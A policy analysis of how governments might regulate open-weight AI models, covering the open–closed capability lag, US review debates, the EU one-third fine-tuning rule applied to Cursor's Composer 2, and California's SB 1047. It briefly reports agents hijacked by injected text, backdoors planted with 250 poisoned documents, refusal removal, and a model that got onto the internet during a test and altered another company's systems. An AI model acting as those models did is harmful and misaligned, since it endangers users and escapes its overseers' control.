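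A lag in months is the time an open model takes to match a level of performance that a closed model reached first. It depends on the tasks chosen, and success at separate tasks does not prove that a model could carry out a long attack on a defended network. The estimate does not cover biology, where the gap could be quite different. Testing the published weights may also understate what attackers could do with an open model after further training, although when OpenAI tried such training on gpt-oss, the model's cyber skills barely improved.

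Subject to those limits, the estimate weakens the case for testing only closed models. If a government review finds that a new closed model can break into a common kind of industrial system, the developer can add filters, restrict the capability to vetted customers and watch for misuse. But if the lag holds, four to seven months after the closed model's release people will be able to download an open model with about the same skill and run it without any of these protections.

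The review still has some value, because it gives the government early warning of what open models will soon be able to do. If the review takes the full 30 days, defenders have five to eight months from its start to repair systems and prepare. But the government gives early access only to trusted partners, so a hospital or small software company that is not among them may learn of the danger much later.

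The lag also affects the plan to include open models once they match GPT-5.6, which came out on 9 July 2026. If GPT-5.6 was at the closed frontier on cyber tasks, open models would reach its level between about November 2026 and February 2027. Going by the British estimate, the first to do so may well be Chinese, in which case a voluntary American programme would not cover them.

According to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share new models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. Without prompt access to the best closed models, the institute's future estimates of how far open models lag behind would be less reliable.

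### Arguments about including open models

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the best-developed case for including open models in the review. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a company must reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not it decides, for business reasons, to publish the weights. His main example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from tests that would apply to 1.1.

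The opposing campaign, led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association, began as a response to proposals stricter than testing. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. The industry statement *Open weights and American AI leadership* appeared on 24 July, during this dispute. MacCarthy says the campaign defended the value of open models and urged the government not to ban them. He also sees value in open models and calls a general ban "a terrible idea", but he disagrees that opposing a ban means exempting them from review.

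Other opponents of restriction worry more about who would control AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that excluding open models might also help Chinese companies.

MacCarthy also wants the government to be able to ban specific models that fail a review, because he thinks the review will have little force otherwise. That would require a new law, since the June order rejects any duty to get permission. Including open models in the present programme would therefore give the government information and perhaps a chance to persuade the developer, but no power to stop a release.

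#### Are safeguards on open models pointless?

Many people argue that testing the safeguards of an open model is useless because users can remove them in minutes. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit group, asked a Chinese open model stripped of its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked.

He replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. This is true, but it isn't the strongest reason to test open models. A closed developer can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job or block an account, and it still controls the original model after somebody distils it.

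Some safeguards protect the user, who has no reason to remove them. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may come across text written to hijack it, such as an instruction to send out the user's passwords. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on two leading American models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. The difference therefore comes from how developers build their models, and a review before release could push them to make models more resistant to hijacking.

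Accidents such as those with Muse Spark and K3 are another reason, because they happened without anyone deliberately removing a safeguard. Finally, testing a model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, can show that it is too dangerous to publish.

#### Can a government enforce a ban?

The reporter Tony Peng makes the usual case against a ban, which is that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy answers that most users get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He points out that governments also ban guns and copyright infringement, even though some people break those laws.

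His argument is stronger for a model as large as K3. Even if somebody compressed its weights to 4 bits each, they would take up

2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. That would fill at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the working memory that the model needs. Few individuals own such equipment, so most would have to rent it. The smaller gpt-oss model, by contrast, runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes, and a ban on models of that size would depend on finding private copies.

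A ban could sharply reduce ordinary commercial use and casual misuse. It would do much less to stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group, which can get the model file and the chips to run it. Similarly, copyright law has made piracy less convenient, but pirated films are still not hard to find. Even a few remaining users may be too many if a model can be used to cause mass harm.

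A ban would also take tools away from defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. Its staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers.

### Options after a foreign developer publishes weights

Once a foreign developer has published a model, the US government can still influence who hosts it, who uses it and what the developer can build next.

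| Measure | Whom it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on hosting sites and cloud providers | Companies under US law that store or run the model | Saved copies, foreign hosts, people with their own hardware |
| Procurement bans | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Other private users |
| Export controls on chips and computing | Chip sellers and data centres that serve foreign developers | Models already published, training on Chinese chips |
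| Disclosure of use | US companies that build on the model | Anyone who hides their use |
| Agreement with China | Chinese developers, before their next release | Developers elsewhere, secret breaches |
| Domestic open releases after independent evaluation | US developers, and users who would switch | People who prefer the foreign model |

Duties on hosts would have the widest effect on a published model within the United States. In 2025 the administration considered an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Requiring that guarantee would be close to a ban, because nobody can reliably prove that a model has no hidden flaw. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the UK institute in which 250 poisoned training documents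 were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. It also acknowledges that no public evidence exists of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model. Requiring hosts to test large models and remove those that fail a published standard would be more workable, and CAISI could test each model once for all hosts if it had the staff.

Procurement bans are easier to justify, since the government is choosing its own suppliers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists them among the measures Washington is using instead of a general ban. They are also needed if the concern is security. In September, Reuters found a US government website using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. But private companies and attackers can still use models banned from procurement.

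The Commerce Department has considered adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would effectively cut off US access without a licence, but it had not done so by October. It has instead applied export controls to computing power. Chinese developers had turned to renting chips in overseas data centres, especially in South-east Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Since 19 November, a new rule has covered certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already provide it must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

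The controls could delay future models considerably. According to VOA, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. Reuters reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027. If such delays continue, the lag behind closed models could grow again, which would give defenders more time. However, K3 remains available, and the controls slow harmless and dangerous models alike without improving how they are tested. They also encourage developers to move to Huawei's chips, over which Washington has less influence.

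The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder measure, which would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, would have to say that its customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Two House committee chairs have also written about the use of Chinese AI to companies including the maker of Composer 2, which is built on a Kimi model. Officials hope that publicity will discourage such use. Customers would learn little about a model's safety from a label giving only its country of origin. Including test results would help them compare models, but neither kind of label would affect someone planning an attack.

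An agreement with China is the only option in the table that could get a Chinese model tested for dangerous capabilities before publication. MacCarthy thinks cooperation is feasible on narrow shared risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, because the two countries already cooperate against online scams and child abuse networks. He would also make compliance with US safety rules a condition of access to the American market for all models, which would give Chinese companies a reason to take part. Excluding open models weakens this position, because the United States would be asking China to test open models without asking the same of its own developers. An agreement would also need a way to check that the tests were thorough, but governments are unlikely to share their most sensitive cyber benchmarks.

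The Manhattan Institute proposes a way to compete with Chinese models. American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. Under the proposal, they would in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after it passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give honest users a tested alternative to models such as K3 and make evaluation part of an open release.

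A model good enough to draw users away from the best Chinese ones would have to be roughly as capable as the closed frontier was four to seven months earlier, at least on cyber tasks, and some models at that level may be too dangerous to publish. The institute itself says the range of models that are both competitive and safe enough is narrow. If an American model failed its evaluation while a similar Chinese one was already available, the evaluators would have to decide how much weight to give that availability. OpenAI faced the same problem of marginal risk with gpt-oss.

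## The EU one-third rule and the question of when a fine-tuned model is a new model

The preamble to the EU AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not explain when this happens. The distinction matters because whoever makes the new model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rule based on training compute.

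A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, an indication of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

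### What a third means in practice

Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the number of parameters, so for ordinary training the threshold is a third of the number of tokens the original developer used. Someone who modifies a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens to become a provider.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed threshold, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, would treat people who modify large models differently from those who modify small ones. But a relative threshold also allows the most modification to the largest models. A company could add 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without reaching the threshold. That is more than three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model poses systemic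 risk.

Modifiers do not always know how much compute the original developer used. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

- for a systemic-risk model, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

These fallback values can be much stricter than the main rule. The 70-billion-parameter model in the first section took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its threshold under the main rule is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24. If the original developer did not disclose the training compute and a modifier could not estimate it, the modifier would face a threshold 63 times lower. This should seldom matter for open-weight models, since anyone can count the parameters and many developers publish the number of training tokens, which together are enough to estimate the compute.

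The rule does not apply to the original developer or to a contractor working on its behalf. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the Commission may look at who controls the weights to decide who made the modification.

### The duties of a modifier who crosses the line

If the original is not a systemic-risk model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public data summary need to cover only the data it added. A new provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Under the open-source exemption, a new provider that publishes its version on qualifying terms would need only the copyright policy and the data summary.

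If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, so the modifier has the full upper-tier duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

These duties can apply to a modifier before the original developer. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that someone who significantly changes such a model has had duties for the modification since 2 August 2025.

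A modifier who stays below the one-third threshold may still have duties under another part of the Act. The Act distinguishes models from AI systems, the products built on them, and has separate rules for high-risk systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose modification makes a system high-risk may become that system's provider. That depends on what people use the system for, not on the amount of compute.

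### When the combined compute passes 10^25

A modification can also push a model above the systemic-risk threshold when the original was below it. According to Mondaq's *Clarifying obligations under the AI Act*, under the April 2025 draft a modifier who passed the one-third threshold could have systemic-risk duties if the modified model itself reached the compute threshold. In the final version, the section on modifiers covers only originals that are already systemic-risk models. But under the annex on compute, providers who build on existing weights should include the compute used to train those weights, which leads to the same result.

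Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 4 × 10^24. The addition is 57% of the original, so the company becomes a provider. Its model's training compute totals 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk.

Now suppose the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is again 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original. The company is not a provider by the one-third criterion, and the original developer's own model never reached the threshold. Nobody clearly has to test the result. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since

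7.5 × 10^24 × (1 + 1/3) = 10^25

The Commission could still act in such a case, because the one-third criterion is only indicative and crossing 10^25 FLOP might itself count as a significant change. It could also designate the model as posing systemic risk. Both routes depend on somebody noticing the model, because a modifier who is not a provider has no duty to report it.

### A small fine-tune

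Fine-tuning the same 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, as calculated in the first section. The modifier would need 50,000 times as much to reach a third of that model's original compute. The fallback threshold for a systemic-risk model is about 79,000 times the fine-tuning compute, and even the one for other models is about 800 times.

This result is reasonable for a company that trains a model on contracts, because requiring a copyright policy and an EU representative for a few hours of training would be odd. But the rule treats that training the same as an attacker's removal of a model's refusals, which may need far less compute, as the experiments on small fine-tunes showed.

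It is also unclear who is responsible for a model when its modification falls below the one-third threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible. There may be an exception when the modifier sells the model under its own name, which many modifiers do. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything. A provider can demand reports and audit rights by contract, but Orrick warns that such terms could disqualify a licence from the open-source exemption.

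### Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released the coding model Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this came out only after Kimi employees looked into the model, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the omission was a mistake. Moonshot did not object, and its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, describes an authorised commercial partnership.

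Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of further training. Cursor first trained the model on a large dataset, mostly code, to improve its knowledge of programming, then used large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions.

Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. The other three-quarters came from Cursor's training. On those figures,

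added compute ÷ original compute = 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3

The threshold is one-third of the original model's training compute, so a modifier crosses it by supplying more than a quarter of the final model's total compute. Composer 2 exceeds the threshold ninefold.

Robinson's figure is rough, and he gave it while the company was being criticised for hiding the base model and had a strong reason to emphasise its own contribution. The Decoder instead reports it as a quarter of the pretraining. It is also unclear what he counted. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate attempts, in addition to the compute that updates the weights. For models outside the systemic-risk tier, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" and does not explain whether generating attempts qualifies. Even so, Composer 2 would fall below the one-third threshold only if almost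 nine-tenths of Cursor's compute did not count.

Whether the total passes 10^25 FLOP is less certain, because Robinson gave a share and not an amount. Assume, purely for illustration, that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 30 trillion tokens:

| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's training | 3 × 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2 in total | sum of the two | 2.3 × 10^25 |

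The conclusion holds even if the assumption is far off. If Cursor did supply three-quarters of the compute, the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP as long as Kimi K2.5 was trained on more than about 13 trillion tokens. Kimi K2.5 alone would reach that threshold only at about 52 trillion tokens. So Composer 2 may well be in the EU's strictest tier even though its base model is not.

Against this, Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is too specialised to be a general-purpose model. The European Commission accepts that a model with enough compute may exceptionally lack the generality of a general-purpose model, and Cursor calls Composer 2 a specialised model for software engineering. However, the company also lists answering questions and writing plans among its uses. Cursor could instead concede that the model is general-purpose but argue that it does not match the most advanced ones. Its own report weakens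 that argument by describing the model's coding scores as comparable to those of state-of-the-art systems.

The successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that its own training accounts for 85% of the compute, which is 5.7 times the base model's share. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a summary of the release, lists the additional training data as undisclosed. The rule could have a practical effect here, because an EU provider must publish a summary of that data.

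Cursor also trains Composer on users' reactions and releases an improved version several times a day. Such frequent updates matter for companies still below the one-third threshold, because Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether a modifier's successive changes add up. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. If the changes did not add up, a company could stay below a third indefinitely by training in small steps. The problem is harder when different companies make the changes. If three firms each added 20% to the compute behind the version they received, the final model would have 73% more compute behind it than the original, but none of the three would be a provider.

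### Compute-equivalent gain

The one-third rule is based on the assumption that the compute used for a modification is a fair guide to its effect. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt this. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) use it as one of their main pieces of evidence in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

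Davidson and colleagues measured improvements made after a model's main training as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement. If a modified model does as well on a test as an unmodified one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Most of the techniques studied had a gain of more than 5, and many exceeded 20, though fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. A modifier who reached the one-third threshold through ordinary further training would increase total compute by a factor of only 1.33. A technique that uses little compute can therefore improve a model much more than ordinary further training with the amount of compute at which the Commission expects a significant change.

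Some techniques, such as step-by-step prompts, need no training at all. The added training compute is then zero, and the rule can never apply.

These gains are specific to the test used. A twentyfold gain in mathematics does not mean the model is as good at everything as one trained with twenty times the compute. Gains from separate techniques also may not multiply when the techniques are combined. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers now apply many of the same techniques before release, which should leave less for a modifier to add.

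### Whether reinforcement learning has changed the picture

When Davidson and colleagues wrote, most improvements made after the main training took little compute. Cursor's figures suggest that a company may now use several times a model's original training compute to train it further. The Commission anticipated something like this in 2025, when it conceded that few modifications would meet its criterion at first and called the rule primarily forward-looking.

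Researchers still disagree about how far such training creates new abilities. Some think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. One way to check is to give the model several attempts at each task and keep the best. If training only improved reliability, the average score would rise while the best-of-several score stayed about the same. Cursor found that both scores rose throughout Composer 2's reinforcement learning, which suggests that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. This is the company's own result on coding tasks, and OpenAI had much less success when it used reinforcement learning to improve gpt-oss at cyberattacks.

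The two Composer models also perform differently, although they share Kimi K2.5 as a base. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer's command line, Composer 2 scored 61.7% and Composer 2.5 scored 69.3%, close to the 69.4% that Cursor lists for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A regulator who had tested only Kimi K2.5 would have learned rather little about either Composer.

The one-third rule is more useful than it would have been in 2023, because at least one important kind of modification now uses enough compute to be covered. But modifications that use little compute are still as effective as they were. A company can also benefit from somebody else's training compute by distilling a stronger model into an open one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the stronger model, so the open model could become much more capable while staying far below the one-third threshold.

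### Three ways to deal with modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, which lawmakers can combine. They found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm, although they think this may partly be because harm is hard to trace back to a modification.

#### Regulating the modifiers

A government could require modifiers to test for new dangerous capabilities, report incidents or avoid training on certain material, such as data about chemical and biological weapons. It could then act directly against someone who makes a model more dangerous. Well-meaning companies would learn what the law requires, and officials could use even a light duty, such as registration, to see who is modifying which models.

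So many people modify models that regulating them all would be difficult. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Many modifiers are individuals or start-ups for whom compliance would be expensive, and a regulator could inspect only a few. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to comply well.

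#### Regulating the original developer

The alternative is to make the original developer responsible for what modifiers might do. The developer could check customers' identities, restrict and monitor fine-tuning, and leave a safety margin in its own tests. Such developers are few, they have money and expertise, and several already do some of this voluntarily.

This approach gives the regulator no power over the person who makes the harmful change. A company could exploit that by having a subsidiary do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. The law could prevent this by treating the two companies as one, as the Commission's guidelines do for a provider and anyone acting on its behalf. Developers might also respond by forbidding all modifications or by keeping extensive records of their customers' activity.

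Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these duties would be impractical for open models. Regulating original developers is therefore quite a strong approach for closed models, but its effectiveness for open models depends almost entirely on what the developer does before release.

#### Relying on tort law and guidance

Governments could also clarify how tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness, applies to modifiers, without passing new rules. Tort law covers dangers that nobody thought to regulate, and it places little burden on careful modifiers because it applies only after harm has occurred. A company that adapts a model for medicine should also find it easier than the original developer to foresee medical mistakes. Governments can complement tort law with voluntary guidance, which lets them try out requirements before making them compulsory. Courts may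 also use the guidance to judge whether a modifier took reasonable care.

But many small modifiers will ignore guidance, and victims will struggle to prove which model caused the harm or that its maker was careless. Courts also develop the law slowly. More fundamentally, for the worst risks, such as a deliberate mass attack, compensation comes too late, and a small modifier could not pay it anyway.

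Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance immediately and placing duties on original developers whenever a government regulates powerful models. They would regulate modifiers only if monitoring shows that these measures leave unacceptable risks. That order makes sense for a government concerned mainly with closed models. The case for some duties on modifiers is stronger for open-weight models, because the original developer loses control of a model once its weights are public.

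### A test based on risk

If duties on modifiers do become necessary, Williams and colleagues propose a way to limit them to the modifications most likely to be dangerous. A modifier would be covered if the original model is already subject to regulation and at least one of these conditions also holds:

- The modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way.
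- The modifier has other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk. Examples are a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks relevant to high-risk fields, or the use of a substantial amount of compute.

A covered modifier would have to register with the authorities, stating which model it changed, how, and what it intends to do with the result. It would also have to show either that the change does not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it has reduced the risk sufficiently, for instance by adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment.

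A modifier can meet the duty to show acceptable risk by relying on the original developer's safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, and showing that the modification does not materially change it. Williams and colleagues compare this to aviation, where a company that wants to fit new wing tips to an approved aircraft must show how they affect the whole aircraft. The EU's lower tier requires much less, because the modifier only has to document its own change.

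The table applies both approaches to three cases. It assumes that the regulated models are those in the EU's upper tier.

| Modification | Added compute relative to the original | EU one-third rule | Test by Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on contracts | 1/150,000 | Not a provider | Not covered, because the original is below 10^25 FLOP |
| Composer 2 | About 3 times, by Cursor's account | Provider, possibly of a systemic-risk model | Covered only if Kimi K2.5 is itself regulated |
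| A systemic-risk model whose refusals a researcher removes | Tiny | Not a provider | Covered |

#### The contract model

If the contract company had started from a systemic-risk model, it would still probably escape the test, because it used very little compute and did not set out to weaken any safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken refusals, but the company is covered only if it knows this has happened. A company that tests its model and finds the damage therefore takes on duties it would have avoided by not testing. Lawmakers could correct this by requiring every business that modifies a regulated model to run a short standard check, or by covering modifiers who should have known.

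#### Composer 2

If Kimi K2.5 took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, as seems likely, the test oddly doesn't cover Cursor for Composer 2, no matter how much compute Cursor added. Williams and colleagues restricted their test to models that are already regulated so that it would reinforce the existing rules without extending them. That works for small changes, but it makes more sense to treat a modifier that does most of the training as an original developer, as the one-third rule does. Using both approaches works better than using either alone.

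If Kimi K2.5 were regulated, Cursor's modified version would probably be covered too, because of the compute Cursor used and the model's improved coding. Cursor would then have to show that the modifications had not also improved the model's hacking ability to an unacceptable degree. Registration would also have revealed the Kimi base to the authorities from the start. Williams and colleagues suggest a less burdensome way to reveal the base model, borrowed from food law, in which modifiers keep a record of the model they started from and what they did to it.

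#### The safety researcher

A researcher who removes a model's refusals to study them has deliberately altered a safeguard, so the test covers the work regardless of its purpose or cost. The researcher could meet the duties by registering the altered model and keeping it on a secure machine, which is a small burden for a single experiment. But a group comparing many attacks on many models might produce hundreds of altered versions, and registering each one would slow the research that better safeguards depend on.

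Letting researchers register a whole project once would avoid most of that burden, provided they do not release the altered weights. If they publish the weights, the secure machine no longer limits the risk, and they should have to show that the model is safe enough without its refusals. Someone who removes a model's refusals to misuse it and posts it anonymously will not register, but the duty to register might still give a regulator grounds to have the copy removed from a hosting site.

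## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

The EU's one-third rule leaves it unclear who is responsible for a model after a small modification. California's legislature tried to settle this in 2024 by passing State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required the developer of a very large model to take reasonable care that neither the model nor altered copies of it caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require developers to publish documents and report incidents, but these laws deal much less with altered copies.

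### Models and copies under SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, and the dollar amounts would have been adjusted for inflation.

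Anyone whose fine-tuning of a model passed both thresholds became a developer with the full duties. For fine-tuning below those thresholds, the bill was meant to leave responsibility with the original developer by treating the altered copy as a "covered model derivative". That term also included exact copies and copies combined with other software.

The final wording did not quite achieve this, because it put the $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative as well:

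| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Status in the final text | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million | New covered model | The modifier |
| Less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP but more than $10 million | Derivative | The original developer |
| $10 million or less | Neither, read literally | Unclear |

Almost all fine-tuning belongs in the last row. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, $10 million buys

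(10^7 ÷ 2) hours × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

At the same rate, the fine-tune on 100 million tokens described in the first section would cost about $60. Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost well over a hundred thousand times that amount.

This was probably a drafting mistake. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described a mid-2024 version in which every copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP was a derivative, whatever the fine-tuning cost. A June 2024 analysis by the California State Assembly also gives the fine-tuning threshold without a cost condition. Lawmakers seem to have added the $10 million condition to protect small modifiers and then repeated it where it did harm. A court might have corrected the error, since the bill required courts to interpret it liberally in favour of its purposes.

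SB 1047 would have required the original developer's testing procedure to address "post-training modifications", which the bill defined broadly enough to include any fine-tuning, however cheap, and the removal of safeguards.

### Reasonable care and the shutdown requirement

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft, write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

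Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it included a form of marginal-risk test.

The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause such harm. This rule was demanding, but it did not require proof of safety. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, whether it followed the protocol, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how all this compared with what developers of similarly powerful models did. None of these factors would have been decisive. A test that removed the model's refusals,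 like the one OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss, would have been much stronger evidence of care than a test that left them in place.

SB 1047 also voided any contract term that required people to take on liability under the bill in exchange for using the developer's products. A company therefore could not release its weights under a licence that shifted this liability to anyone who modified the model. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, these maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

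The shutdown requirement alarmed people who publish weights, and lawmakers narrowed it. In the final text, a full shutdown means ending the model's training and stopping the copies and derivatives the developer controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes a duty to turn off models that companies "directly control".

The amendment made the duty possible to meet but nearly useless for published weights, because a developer could comply by shutting down its own service while thousands of downloaded copies kept running. Cloud companies could have filled part of the gap, since the bill required them to be able to cut off any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model. But a customer who only runs or fine-tunes a model needs far less computing than that.

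### Answering for changes that nobody has made yet

Lawmakers limited the shutdown and incident reporting requirements to copies the developer controls, but they didn't limit the duty of reasonable care or the ban on risky releases in this way. The dispute over the bill centred on this missing limit. Developers of open models and many academics objected that nobody can answer for changes that strangers will make later. A company can test its model against current fine-tuning methods, but it doesn't know what data and tools will exist in two years.

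The bill's supporters pointed to the amendments and the high thresholds. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Wiener stressed the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one, which would exempt most smaller start-ups. This addresses start-ups' worries about their own paperwork, but not the objection about unknown changes, which concerns the company that trains the original model.

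A better reply is that reasonable care depends on what a developer could foresee, and by 2024 developers could foresee that others might remove a model's refusals. Testing for this also costs little compared with a $100 million training run. The bill covered only harms that the developer's creation or release of the model had caused or materially enabled, so a company would not have been liable for everything a modified copy did.

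The objection still has some force, because nobody knew how a court would treat a release that seemed careful at the time but looked reckless three years later, after someone found a cheap way to make the model much more capable. A company could avoid that uncertainty by keeping the weights private. Academics would then have lost models they could study, even though the bill placed no duty on them. The bill did offer academics a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and it reserved seats for two academics and a member of the open-source community on the nine-member board that would approve its regulations.

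### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The governor's reasons for vetoing the bill had little to do with this dispute, and Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, never mentions open weights, fine-tuning or derivatives. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

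Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted it might have to act alone. Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. He also said the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, but this is a reason to add rules for them and does little to show that the largest models need no duty of care. His complaint about basic functions is also weaker for open weights, because a developer who publishes a model for harmless office work cannot stop others from using it for something else.

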